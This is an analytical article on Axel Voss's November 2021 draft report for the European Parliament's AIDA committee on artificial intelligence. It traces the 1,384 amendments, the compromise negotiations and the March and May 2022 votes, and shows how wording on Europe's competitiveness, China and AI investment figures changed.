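# Axel Voss's draft report for the European Parliament's AIDA committee, and how amendments changed it (2021–2022)

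## The committee and the draft report of November 2021

In 2021, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), wrote the draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age for one of Parliament's temporary committees. He argued that the European Union was losing a global technology race and needed more investment and lighter rules to catch up. Other MEPs tabled 1,384 amendments, and the committee adopted a much changed text in March 2022.

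### The committee and its rapporteur

MEPs created the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave it 33 members and a term of 12 months, which Parliament later extended by six. AIDA had to analyse the effect of AI on the EU economy, examine the difficulties of putting AI to use, study what other countries were doing, and produce a roadmap of common objectives. These tasks were mostly economic, but the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work* notes that MEPs had also asked for a digital transition that was "human-centric" and consistent with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People who cared more about rights than growth could therefore appeal to the mandate too.

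MEPs sit in political groups, not by country. The largest, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), had 177 members, about a quarter of the house. The others were the centre-left S&D, the liberal Renew, the Greens/EFA, The Left, the conservative ECR and the far-right ID, and a few MEPs (NI) belonged to no group. The groups shared out the chairs of the special committees, and AIDA's went to Renew. The committee's members elected Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as chair on 23 September 2020, as Agence Europe reported in *Dragoș Tudorache elected chairman of European Parliament special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020). Voss, of the EPP, became rapporteur, the MEP who drafts a committee's report and leads the negotiations on it. Each of the other groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with the rapporteur.

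Voss, a lawyer and Christian Democrat born in 1963, had sat in Parliament since 2009. *Axel Voss*, a profile by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists his work for the EPP on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), airline passenger records and copyright. He became widely known through the copyright directive, which he took over as rapporteur in June 2017. According to CREATe's *Axel Voss replaces Terese Comodini Cachia as Rapporteur for the Copyright Directive* (2017), he fully backed the disputed new right for press publishers, on which his predecessor had softened.

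AIDA's text was an own-initiative report, which Parliament writes without a legislative proposal before it. The resulting resolution states Parliament's position but is not binding. Only the European Commission can propose most EU laws, and it need not act when Parliament asks. Still, Maurer and Wolf (2020), in a study for Parliament, called such reports a widely underestimated means of shaping the EU's agenda. On 21 April 2021 the Commission had proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. Other committees were responsible for it and AIDA could not amend it, but the Portuguese law firm VdA expected AIDA's report to shape the negotiations.

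### What Voss argued

The draft, dated 2 November 2021, is a motion for a resolution with 165 numbered paragraphs. Nearly all of them open with a verb such as "notes" or "stresses", with the European Parliament as its subject. A group that disliked one of Voss's phrases therefore had to get it removed or see Parliament adopt it as its own view.

In the first eight paragraphs of *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, Voss (2021) argued that a fourth industrial revolution, which runs on data and algorithms, had set off a global race and that Europe had fallen behind. He called the race a "fight for survival" and warned that without swift action the EU would become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". He saw AI as the key technology in this race but considered it mostly harmless, so he wanted legislators to regulate the few dangerous uses and leave the rest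 to companies. He put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at more than EUR 11 billion, though he must have meant trillion, since he compared the figure to China's GDP in 2020.

Voss (2020) had already made the same diagnosis in January 2020, before AIDA existed, in *A manifesto for Europe's digital sovereignty and geo-political competitiveness*. The trade association Eurosmart, in *MEP Axell Voss' manifesto on digital sovereignty*, summed it up with the same words, "digital colony". Several demands in the draft come from the manifesto almost unchanged. AIDA's first year of public hearings and working papers gave Voss material for a case he had largely settled beforehand.

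The draft has five chapters. Chapter 1 is the introduction, and chapter 2 contains case studies. In chapter 3, Voss compared the EU with the United States and China on regulation, markets and investment, and concluded that the EU trailed both in virtually every category except regulation. Chapter 4 contains the "EU Roadmap for AI". Chapter 5, titled "an urgent call for action!", assigns the follow-up to Parliament's standing committees.

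### The six case studies

The case studies follow the main topics of AIDA's hearings. In each one, Voss described what AI could do, what risks it posed and what obstacles it faced.

On health, Voss wrote that AI already detects some diseases, such as breast cancer, earlier and more accurately than doctors do, and that it could make new drugs cheaper and faster to develop. He argued that limited access to patients' data, for which he largely blamed the GDPR, was holding back its use, as was uncertainty about who is responsible when a machine misdiagnoses a patient.

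The second study concerns the Green Deal, the EU's programme for becoming climate-neutral. Voss cited an estimate that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030, through better control of electricity grids, less traffic, and less fertiliser and water use on farms. He complained that only six member states had given AI a strong place in their Green Deal plans.

External policy and security is the most pessimistic of the six. Voss was worried about weapons that kill without human oversight, and about AI in missile launch facilities, which could escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening. He also discussed the competition over technical standards. Chinese nationals had taken leading positions in the three largest international standards bodies, and China had signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries.

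On competitiveness, Voss feared a two-tier economy in which companies that adopted AI early would pull ahead and many others would go bankrupt. He also feared that the large technology firms, which already held most of the data, would capture most of the gains. European start-ups with good ideas tended to stay small or sell to those firms.

The study on democracy covers disinformation, surveillance by authoritarian governments and the power of the big platforms. In it, Voss also complained that laws move more slowly than technology and that many policymakers call for outright bans on some uses of AI without first examining whether they are necessary or proportionate.

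Voss expected AI to raise productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035 and to create better jobs than those it replaced, though he acknowledged that it might widen income inequality. His main worry about the labour market was the shortage of skills. According to the figures he used, 52% of the European workforce urgently needed retraining, and the EU had 7.8 million ICT specialists in 2019, only one in six of them women, against a projected need of 20 million.

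Voss concluded from these studies that the obstacles common to every field are legal uncertainty, insufficient digital infrastructure and a lack of AI skills. His own text only partly supports this. The passages on health and competitiveness deal mainly with legal uncertainty, and the one on work mainly with skills. In the Green Deal study, he named a shortage of environmental data as the obstacle and did not mention unclear law or untrained staff. The roadmap is still largely a response to the three obstacles.

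### The roadmap

AIDA's mandate required a roadmap and supplied its title, "A Europe fit for the digital age", but Voss, as rapporteur, chose its direction. He admitted that the EU has no legislative power over many of the roadmap's points, and he proposed to get round this with a political process like the Lisbon Agenda of 2000, a ten-year economic reform programme through which the EU had put pressure on its member states. Parliament's character limit kept many recommendations out of the official draft, and Voss put the full version on his website.

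The roadmap has seven headings. Under the first, a favourable regulatory environment, Voss asked the Commission to propose new digital laws only as regulations. An EU regulation applies directly and in the same words in every country, whereas a directive sets a goal that each of the 27 national parliaments writes into law in its own way. His manifesto had listed the copyright directive, his own file, among the laws that would end in 27 different versions. In 2024 he said that the EU should not repeat with AI the mistakes it had made in implementing that directive (Kroet and Armangau, 2024, *'Avoid repeating GDPR mistakes with AI,' Axel Voss warns EU*). The same heading covers his proposals on data protection, supervision and liability.

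The second heading is the completion of the digital single market. Voss found most national AI strategies vague and wanted governments to rewrite them with measurable actions. He also called for removing barriers to market entry and reforming competition law so that authorities could act against new monopolies and collusion by pricing algorithms.

Under "digital green infrastructure", Voss called for 5G in all urban areas by 2030, a timetable for its successor, 6G, and a strategy for fibre in the countryside, where half of households had no fibre connection. He thought the EUR 2.07 billion that the EU had set aside for digital networks under its Connecting Europe Facility was insufficient, and he wanted public funds to pay for 5G where private companies would not build it. He also wanted all of this infrastructure to be climate-neutral by 2030.

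The largest sums appear under the fourth heading, an "ecosystem of excellence". Voss called for combined public and private investment in the EU of at least EUR 20–25 billion a year. The paragraph covers research into digital technologies in general, and he did not say how much of the total should go to AI or how much governments and companies should each contribute. Elsewhere, the draft put private investment in European AI at EUR 3.4 billion in 2018 and public investment at about EUR 1 billion a year, so if he meant AI alone, the target was roughly five times the existing level.

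Voss proposed spending a further EUR 1 billion or so a year for ten years on an AI "lighthouse", a single leading research centre under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The lighthouse would also host regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out risky but promising applications for a limited time. He wanted a single centre because he thought Europe scattered its efforts. He criticised the EU's planned innovation hubs for being "dotted across the continent", and he wanted the existing research networks to join in one mission with clear milestones. He asked for more university chairs in AI and competitive salaries to stop researchers leaving for America and China. For everyone else, he proposed free online courses and a common framework of AI skills, with a central body to coordinate training across the member states.

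The section under the fifth heading, an "ecosystem of trust", is thin. The Commission had used that phrase in its 2020 White Paper for the legal rules that would make AI trustworthy. Voss's section covers information campaigns, digital public services that 80% of EU citizens should be using within five years, and AI in health care, which implies that trust comes mostly from familiarity.

The sixth item is an industrial strategy to reduce dependence on foreign hardware and software, though Voss insisted that he did not mean protectionism. Start-ups would receive public support at every stage of their growth, so that being sold to a larger firm would no longer be the obvious outcome. The EU would also form a technology alliance with countries that share its values.

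Under the last heading, security and military deterrence, Voss wanted the police to use more AI and purely military AI to be exempt from civilian law. He also wanted member states to transfer cybersecurity powers to the EU, and he thought the EU, together with NATO, should consider using AI for counter-strikes against repeat cyber-attackers.

In chapter 5, Voss wrote that Parliament needs a digital committee with legislative powers. In the manifesto he had called it a "rapid reaction committee", with permanent rapporteurs and laws ready within months instead of years. AIDA itself had shown the problem, since it studied AI for more than a year but had no say over the AI Act. But several standing committees handled digital laws, and they would have had to give some of them up.

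### The presentation of 9 November 2021

Voss presented the draft to AIDA in Brussels on the morning of 9 November 2021. His best argument was about values. He told the committee that if the EU did not act, its values would be marginalised and its companies sidelined, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*. The two losses are connected because whoever builds a technology decides much of how it works, including what it records about people and who may see it. If Europe buys its AI from abroad, it also accepts the developers' decisions, and China's advance in the standards bodies suggested to Voss that some of those decisions would suit a surveillance state. An MEP who cared greatly about privacy but not at all about market share would therefore still have a reason to want a strong European AI industry.

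In his statement for the European Parliament's press release *Artificial intelligence*, Voss said that the EU must effectively combat the risks of some uses, but that most applications carried no risk and brought large benefits in transport and medicine. He described the EU as "miles behind the US and China" and said its one remaining advantage was its skill at setting standards, because others might adopt its rules if it wrote workable ones first.

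In a live Facebook interview, which EU Reporter published as *AI*, Voss argued that AI systems learn from data, that the big collectors are American and Chinese, and that Europe cannot compete if it makes little data available, including personal data. He said too many people thought the GDPR untouchable. He granted that it had become a global standard, but added that "you only stay in the first place if you are always improving." The GDPR also provides evidence against his argument. The EU set the global standard for data protection without leading the industries that depend on data, which suggests that it can export rules from a weak market position. Voss could answer that AI moves faster, and speed was the point he stressed most. He said Europe had to "concentrate, prioritise, invest".

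The committee was to vote in March 2022 and the full Parliament in May. Table.Media's *AIDA report on AI* (2021), published on the day of the presentation, called many of the draft's points not very controversial but predicted that some recommendations would cause a lot of argument.

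## From 1,384 amendments to one text: the negotiation and the vote of 22 March 2022

The official draft has 37 pages. Voss also put a 55-page full version on his website, with the roadmap recommendations that the character limit had kept out of the official draft. In the explanatory statement at the end of the official copy published by the European Parliament (2022), he promised to table all the missing paragraphs as amendments on 6 December 2021. Until then, readers could find them online, highlighted in yellow.

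The cut put these paragraphs at a disadvantage. Text already in a draft stays unless a committee majority votes to change or remove it, whereas an amendment gets in only if a majority votes for it. Voss's missing recommendations therefore needed a majority, just as his opponents' proposals did. MEPs had until noon on 16 December to table amendments, ten days after the date Voss had named, according to the minutes of the committee's last meeting, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022).

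### Who tabled the amendments

Parliament published the amendments in five volumes dated 21 December 2021. The first contains numbers 1 to 281, and the others end at 555, 825, 1,108 and 1,384. That is more than eight amendments for each of the draft's 165 paragraphs. Some of them were part of a revolt against the rapporteur, but the total also includes a good deal of repetition, many trivial additions and a fair number of amendments by Voss himself.

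The first 35 amendments concern only the list of treaties, laws and studies that precedes paragraph 1, not Voss's argument. Of these, 30 come from The Left and S&D. In the first volume, the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), The Left asked to add, among other things, the Paris climate agreement, the EU directive on electronic waste and a Human Rights Watch report on AI and the social safety net. Amendments 1 and 2, one from each group, are identical and add the treaty article on data protection.

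The opening pages of four of the volumes contain 88 amendments and give a rough idea of who wrote the rest. S&D members tabled 28 of them, The Left 26, the EPP 13, the Greens 9 (three jointly with S&D members) and Renew 6, while the ECR, ID and the non-attached members tabled two each. Voss signed ten of the EPP's 13. At that rate, he would have signed about 150 of the 1,384 amendments, though these 88 are not a random sample because they come from the front of each volume. Thirty-five of the 88 add to the list of documents, and S&D, the Greens and The Left tabled 33 of the other 53. The total overstates the dissent, but most of the amendments came from groups to Voss's left.

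Some of Voss's own amendments added new paragraphs, as he had announced. Two of these follow paragraph 104 in the fourth volume, the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), and one of them explains how regulatory sandboxes work. The amendment just before it, tabled for the Greens by the German MEP Damian Boeselager, gives the same explanation almost word for word. It leaves out Voss's claims that sandboxes would expose regulatory obstacles to innovation and might protect users better than the existing rules. The Greens probably found Voss's paragraph in the full version on his website and edited it before Boeselager tabled it.

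In other amendments, Voss rewrote passages of his own official draft. He changed paragraph 1, on the fourth industrial revolution, to mention computing capacity as well as data and algorithms. He also proposed a new version of paragraph 63, on the ethical and legal problems of AI. The third volume of amendments, the European Parliament's *Amendements 556* (2021), contains eight rival versions of that paragraph. Members of all seven groups wanted to rewrite it, as did Sabrina Pignedoli, a non-attached Italian.

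The amendments on the AI lighthouse, the single research centre for which Voss wanted about EUR 1 billion a year, show that an MEP could sign one amendment and table another that conflicted with it. In the last volume, the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), Voss and 15 EPP colleagues went further and insisted that the centre be a single region, chosen by experts, and not a distributed network. Jörgen Warborn, also of the EPP, separately tabled nearly the same text. Henna Virkkunen, another EPP member, signed Voss's amendment but also tabled her own for a distributed lighthouse built on existing regional centres. Six S&D members tabled Virkkunen's wording without its sentence on sandboxes.

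Five of those six S&D members also signed an amendment with Brando Benifei of Italy, which supported a distributed centre too but kept the sandboxes and named no sum. The Left accepted the lighthouse and the billion a year but not the sandboxes, and the Greens wanted to delete the whole paragraph. The seven amendments differ mainly on whether to have the centre at all, whether it should be in one place, how much to spend and whether companies could test risky products there. Voss's own group was divided on whether the centre should be in one place. The S&D was also inconsistent on paragraph 104, where three of its members signed one version calling for a new EU agency for AI, another calling for a board, and a third that left the choice open.

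When members of rival groups table the same sentences, they have often received them from the same outside organisation. Avicenna, which promotes computer simulation in medicine, suggested one of the tabled amendments to Voss, according to the VPH Institute's *AIDA Committee meeting* (2022). The institute works in the same field and was following the report for its passages on health.

### Compromise amendments

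AIDA debated the amendments on 13 January 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination* reports that the groups disagreed over how the future AI Act should fit with the GDPR. Boeselager pressed for action against discrimination, and Voss asked the committee to pay particular attention to data. The committee had little time for a long argument, as a notice from IEU Monitoring (2022) already gave 22 March as the date of its vote.

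Committees usually deal with this many amendments through compromise amendments. The rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs negotiate a new text to replace all the amendments to one passage, and the committee votes on it before any of the originals. If the committee adopts the compromise, the amendments it covers fall without a vote. If the committee rejects it, the originals are put to the vote one by one, and no group can be sure what the passage will look like afterwards, which gives all of them a reason to settle.

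Nine days after AIDA's vote, two other committees used the method for a law on transfers of crypto-assets. According to the European Parliament's voting list, *ECON-LIBE Voting Session* (2022), they adopted "compromise A" by 74 votes to 37, with 7 abstentions, and 31 amendments fell as a result.

Negotiators may put an amendment's content into a compromise even if the amendment itself falls. Paragraph 1 of Voss's report is a small example. Voss, the S&D and the Greens had each tabled a version that added computing power to data and algorithms as a source of the digital revolution. Renew wanted to mention the environment, and The Left wanted to replace the history of steam, electricity and computers with a warning about cobalt, tungsten and other raw materials. The Greens also wanted to drop the term "fourth industrial revolution" and require the digital transition to respect fundamental rights.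 The committee's report kept the term. In that report, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), the revolution draws on "powerful algorithms and computing capacity".

The method makes it harder to know what MEPs thought. Nobody votes on the fallen amendments, so there is no record of how many members would have supported The Left on raw materials or Voss on the single region. A group that likes most of a compromise must accept the rest or vote against all of it.

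The committee's make-up pushed Voss towards a broad deal. If all 33 members voted for or against, a majority needed 17 votes. The EPP had nine, Renew five and the ECR three, so an alliance of the centre and the right could have passed a text with no votes to spare. S&D, the Greens, The Left and Renew together had 16, one short. Both sides therefore needed Renew most. A bare majority would also have had little influence, because the influence of a non-binding resolution depends on how much of Parliament supports it.

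### What was still open on 10 February

On 10 February, forty days before the vote, the committee had 75 minutes to discuss the compromises negotiated so far, according to its agenda (European Parliament, *Projet d'ordre du jour*, 2022). Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report debated* that the negotiators had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, such as the study on health. They still had to discuss the Green Deal, job security and some passages on democracy. The roadmap, which contained most of Voss's demands, was also unfinished.

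Voss told the committee that time was short and there was pressure to compromise. He said the liberals had "made an effort", but the disagreements were "always the same": data protection and the GDPR, data generated by AI, geopolitical challenges and whether to mention China by name. Most of these go back to the draft's central argument that Europe was losing a race and that its data rules were slowing it down. The negotiators still had hard questions to settle after finishing chapter 1.

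Benifei welcomed the improvements to the first part and stressed that the approach to AI had to remain human-centred. He added that a lot of work remained on issues key to the S&D, although in Mangin's account he did not name them. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, wanted to keep law enforcement out of the report because Parliament would take it up separately. He also asked his colleagues to be positive about AI and concentrate on facts.

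Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian member of the ECR, warned against overburdening companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. Pernando Barrena, a Spanish member of The Left, thought the text still lacked safeguards for democracy and wanted AI to meet higher standards.

Health was the exception, as the VPH Institute found those passages "fairly uncontroversial" and noted no disagreement about them in either debate. This is a little surprising, since Voss had blamed the GDPR for much of the trouble in health research. But MEPs could agree that AI helps doctors and still disagree about patients' data elsewhere.

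The AI Act also complicated the negotiation. Benifei and Tudorache, AIDA's chair, were Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, Benifei for the internal market committee and Tudorache for the civil liberties committee. Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that colleagues accused Voss of trying to link the two files. The suspicion was reasonable, because negotiators on the Act could cite any position AIDA adopted on regulation or policing. Several parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi that the connection should not be exaggerated, and much tougher talks were expected on the Act.

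Progressive groups had objected from the start to the draft's overall picture of dominant international competition and a Europe bound to fall behind. By March the negotiators had rewritten much of the text. They had removed the warning about a "digital colony" and the call to reform the GDPR, but Bertuzzi found that the report had kept Voss's original emphasis on the benefits of AI.

### The two votes of 22 March

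Tudorache opened AIDA's last meeting at 9:01 on 22 March, and members voted remotely on the amendments between 9:00 and 10:00. They adopted every compromise, and the amendments the compromises covered lapsed. The final vote on the amended text opened at 13:45. An hour later Tudorache announced that it had passed with 25 votes in favour, 2 against and 6 abstentions. The committee's mandate ended the next day, so a failed vote could have left AIDA with no report after a year and a half of work.

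All nine EPP members voted in favour, as did the six from S&D, the five from Renew, the three Greens and the two non-attached members. Barrena and Sandra Pereira, both of The Left, voted against. Bourgeois and the two other ECR members abstained, as did the three from ID, including Jordan Bardella of France.

The supporters gave different reasons. Voss said the EU had a unique chance to promote a "human-centric and trustworthy approach" that managed the risks of AI while using its benefits. Boeselager welcomed the strong wording on giving researchers, start-ups and smaller companies access to the AI economy, including training data. He wanted to keep the concentration of the data economy from spreading to AI. Benifei argued that the public would trust AI only if the EU provided safeguards against abuse and undue monitoring. Tudorache, quoted in Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence,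 Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*, connected Europe's AI rules with an intensifying struggle between democracy and authoritarianism.

These statements are surprisingly compatible, given that the people who made them had spent three months arguing. Boeselager's point about data is close to Voss's complaint that European companies have too little of it, but Boeselager blamed the large firms that hold the data, while Voss mostly blamed the law.

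The opponents' reasons must be inferred mainly from their earlier statements and amendments. Barrena had asked in February for stronger safeguards, and his group, The Left, had attacked sandboxes as the industry lobby's main route for bringing in high-risk AI. The adopted report supports sandboxes, which gave the group a concrete reason to vote no. Bourgeois had feared too much regulation, and an abstention would fit someone who shared Voss's economic goals but distrusted the accompanying rules. ID's position is harder to explain. In its amendment to paragraph 63, it had warned of mass surveillance, a concern the left shared, and of illegal interference in the sovereignty of states.

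### The plenary vote

The committee's report went to the full Parliament on 5 April, and MEPs adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The breakdown by group is on the page *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* at HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's roll calls.

| Group | Committee, 22 March | Plenary: for | Plenary: against | Plenary: abstained |
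|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 for | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 6 for | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 5 for | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 for | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| NI | 2 for | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| ECR | 3 abstained | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| ID | 3 abstained | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| The Left | 2 against | 0 | 26 | 8 |

Only four of the 449 voters from the four groups that had made the deal in committee dissented. The ECR also followed its committee members. ID split, and the 22 who voted in favour probably included many of Bardella's French colleagues, since only eight French MEPs across all groups voted against or abstained. Among Italian MEPs, 29 of 69 abstained. Nobody from The Left voted for the resolution, but eight of its members abstained instead of following Barrena and Pereira in voting against it.

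## How the text changed on Europe's place in the world and on the risks of AI

The text MEPs approved in the spring of 2022 still describes Europe as having fallen behind in AI. The negotiators changed Voss's account of why this happened and how bad the consequences would be, and they weakened his claim that nearly all AI is harmless. They changed much less of his description of what AI could do, although S&D members had warned that it was going out of date.

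### The race in the introduction

In paragraphs 2 to 6 of the draft, Voss described a "global tech race" that could move power away from the Western world and in which Europe was fighting to survive. Benifei and other S&D members asked the committee to delete all five paragraphs. They proposed no replacement text of their own, but Benifei and his colleague Miapetra Kumpula-Natri also signed the Greens' rewrites of three of the paragraphs, which are in the European Parliament's first volume of amendments. The deletion requests were probably a starting position for negotiations, since the final introduction draws heavily on those rewrites.

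The Greens proposed that paragraph 2 explain AI's geopolitical importance by the wealth and technical ability that build up in the economies that spend most on it. The negotiators included this explanation in the adopted report and described a "global competition" instead of a race. They also adopted the term digital competitiveness, which Tudorache had proposed in place of digital sovereignty. Voss had written about power shifting away from the West, but the adopted report refers to a possible effect on the "geopolitical power status of entire countries", which could mean any country.

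Voss wrote in paragraph 3 that Europe had dominated technological progress for centuries but had fallen behind in a "winner-takes-most" economy. He feared that its values would be replaced, its companies marginalised and its living standards "drastically reduced". The Left and S&D wanted to delete the whole paragraph, while Renew wanted to cut only the warning about living standards. The Greens wanted to keep the opening about past centuries and replace the rest with a statement that Europe invests far less in AI than the US or China but remains competitive in research. The adopted report includes this comparison and a milder warning that Europeans might lose influence over global standards and see their values "challenged". It omits the warning about living standards.

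The change to paragraph 5 matters most because it gives a different explanation for Europe's weak position in the digital economy. Voss had blamed Europe's failure to commercialise its own inventions, which let foreign corporations take "our best ideas, talent and companies". The Greens and the two S&D members blamed the structure of digital markets. A digital service can grow at little extra cost and often becomes more useful as more people join it, so a few platforms, most of them American, dominate. The negotiators adopted almost all of this explanation, along with the Greens' warning that companies which dominate the data economy are likely to dominate AI as well. They kept Voss's statistic that only eight of the top 200 digital companies are based in the EU.

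If Europe's own weakness is the cause, the remedy is more investment and fewer obstacles for companies. Concentration would instead call for competition law, even if the dominant companies were European. The Greens made this point in another amendment, arguing that the costs of an oligopoly do not depend on where its members are based. They added that most technology companies have customers, shareholders, staff and suppliers in many countries. The negotiators dropped the remark about oligopolies and moved the one about technology companies to the start of the chapter on global competition. It fits poorly there, because the chapter goes on to compare the EU, the US and China as if each company belonged to one of them.

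In paragraph 4, Voss had warned that authoritarian states use digital tools to manipulate people and pose an "existential threat" to democracies. Eva Kaili, a Greek S&D member, wanted to name companies as manipulators too. The adopted report mentions "some corporate actors" before autocratic governments and no longer calls the threat existential.

### "Digital colony"

Paragraph 6 contained the draft's two most dramatic phrases, "fight for survival" and "digital colony". MEPs tabled eight amendments to replace or delete the paragraph, and only one, by Sabrina Pignedoli, kept "digital colony". Voss himself dropped the phrase in December 2021, before the political groups had negotiated anything. In his own amendment, signed by 14 EPP colleagues, the EU would instead end up at the mercy of China, the US and other states. He kept "fight for survival" and the draft's threat from all three.

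In the adopted report, technological leadership "has become a priority in the EU", which without swift action will have to "follow rules and standards set by others". This wording comes largely from other members' amendments. Pignedoli had called the technology race a priority instead of a fight for survival. Ansip and seven Renew colleagues had warned that the EU would have to submit to rules and standards set by others, such as China and the US. The negotiators left out the references to China and the US.

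This threat is weaker than colonisation but closer to the argument about values that Voss had made at the presentation. A reader could accept that argument without believing that the EU was about to lose its independence.

Jörgen Warborn of the EPP wanted the text to criticise regulation more directly. In two amendments, he wrote that rules and a lack of political commitment were holding Europe back, and that it needed fewer regulatory constraints, much more investment and a bolder attitude to AI. Voss tabled almost the same text as a single paragraph, with Warborn among the signatories. The negotiators kept its outline but reversed the point about rules. Paragraph 9 of the adopted report calls for "a clear regulatory framework" and lists it among the things Europe often lacks. It retains Warborn's complaint only as a warning against "unjustified barriers", especially for start-ups and smaller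 firms.

The Left had proposed nearly the opposite, a paragraph saying that society must keep questioning the social and environmental value of each technology because not every advance is progress. The negotiators did not include it, but they did use a broader idea, proposed by The Left, S&D and Renew, that the EU should lead in trustworthy, human-centred AI.

Some MEPs paid little attention to the numbers when amending paragraph 7. Voss and Warborn both corrected AI's expected contribution to the world economy from EUR 11 billion to EUR 11 trillion, but five other amendments kept the 11 billion while changing the words around it. One group of S&D members proposed EUR 2.2 trillion and The Left proposed EUR 15.7 trillion. Estimates that differ by a factor of seven are a poor basis for any argument about what Europe stands to lose. Kumpula-Natri signed both the 2.2 trillion amendment and one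 of those that kept the 11 billion. The negotiators settled on 11 trillion.

### The figures behind the race

Voss set out his evidence in chapter 3, where he concluded that the EU was "on the losing side" and had only a small window of opportunity left. The negotiators replaced or removed many of his figures.

| Measure | Draft report | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | EU EUR 3.4 billion, US 31 billion, China 21 billion (2018) | EU about EUR 1.75 billion, or 7% of yearly equity investment in AI and blockchain |
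| Venture capital and private equity | EU EUR 1.2 billion, US 12.3 billion, China 4.8 billion | EU EUR 2.8 billion, US 12.6 billion, China 4.9 billion (2019) |
| 100 leading AI companies | 4 from the EU, 3 from China, most from the US | "Many" from the US, few from the EU |
| Share of AI start-ups | US 40%, EU 22%, China 11% | US leads; no percentages |
| Companies using AI | 7% of all EU companies | 7% of EU companies with at least 10 employees (2020) |
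| Research spending as a share of GDP | EU 2%, US 2.8% | EU 2.32%, US 3.08% (2020) |
| People who can connect to 5G | EU 25%, US 76% | Unchanged |

The sources vary in quality. Voss took the 100 leading companies from a list on Analytics Insight, a technology news website, and the start-up shares from a 2018 paper by Asgard, a venture capital firm. The United Kingdom was still a member state in 2018, so the EU's 22% almost certainly includes British start-ups. Voss had reason to notice this, because elsewhere in the chapter he called Brexit a severe setback and counted 1,000 AI companies in London alone. Excluding British start-ups would have lowered the EU's share and helped his argument.

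The 7% comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and is the most reliable of these figures, but Voss applied it to all companies. Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the great majority of European businesses. The negotiators corrected his mistake.

Voss took his private investment figures from Deutsche Bank Research. By those figures, the EU accounted for about 6% of the three economies' combined investment. The adopted report gives figures for equity investment in AI and blockchain, and its worldwide total of EUR 25 billion is smaller than the draft's figure for the US alone. The two sets measure different things, so they don't show a trend, but the EU's share is small in both, at 7% in the newer set. The venture capital figures support Voss's argument less strongly. US venture capital falls from about ten times the European amount to four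 and a half times, almost entirely because the European figure more than doubled.

Voss estimated public spending on AI at EUR 1 billion a year in the EU, against 5.1 billion in the US and up to 6.8 billion in China. The negotiators kept this comparison but added that the EU invested between EUR 7.9 billion and 9 billion in AI in 2019, without explaining how the two European figures fit together. The larger figure appears in a paragraph about public investment, but it presumably includes private money and a wider range of spending.

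Later figures support Voss's view of the United States more than his view of China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at 109.1 billion dollars in the US and 9.3 billion in China, and no EU country came close to the American figure. Voss had put China at two thirds of the American level and said it was catching up quickly. The comparison is imperfect because private investment excludes much of the Chinese state's spending. Eurostat found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, almost three times the share in 2020, although the survey's questions have changed since then.

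The negotiators softened the chapter's conclusion more than its evidence required. Voss had placed the EU behind the US and China "in virtually every category"; the adopted report changes this to "many categories" and mentions Europe's strength in industrial software and robotics. It no longer places the EU on the losing side, but describes it as "still far from fulfilling its aspiration" of becoming competitive in AI and at risk of falling further behind in some areas. The negotiators also removed "greater flexibility in digital governance" from the advantages Voss had credited to the US and China, a small but important deletion because it took away a reason for the EU to loosen its own rules.

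### China and like-minded partners

Six weeks before the vote, negotiators still disagreed about whether to name China. They eventually named it where the text described particular policies and removed it from some of the general warnings, including the sentence that had contained the phrase "digital colony". In his draft, Voss had accused countries "such as Russia and China" of developing lethal weapons without human oversight and with little regard for humanity. The adopted report refers to "some countries" instead and recalls Parliament's demand for an international ban on such weapons.

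Voss had accused China of an "offensive" on technical standards, which the negotiators changed to "standards activism". They dropped his point about the Chinese heads of standards bodies, which was weak evidence because the head of such a body cannot simply impose a government's wishes. They kept the references to China's agreements with other countries and the concern that some of its surveillance standards conflict with European values. They also kept Voss's charge that China exports surveillance, social scoring and censorship, but added that China had introduced an ethics code for AI and rules on recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online.

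Voss doubted that the world would agree on minimum standards for AI, because the stakes were too high for the most powerful countries, and he hoped instead for cooperation among democracies. The adopted report keeps this hope but replaces the doubt with a statement that the EU is pushing for a global agreement. The negotiators welcomed work by UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and saw the new EU-US Trade and Technology Council as a possible forum for setting global rules. They also proposed a transatlantic working group on AI. The draft had treated the United States as both a possible coloniser and a natural ally. The final text treats it mainly as an ally, while still criticising the dominance of American platforms.

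The Left was less trusting. In one amendment, its members recalled Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying and asked the EU to be clear-sighted about its supposedly like-minded partners. The negotiators left this out of the introduction. It would have conflicted with the praise for the new council, but it was a fair concern about an alliance built on shared values in privacy and data.

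### How much of AI is harmless?

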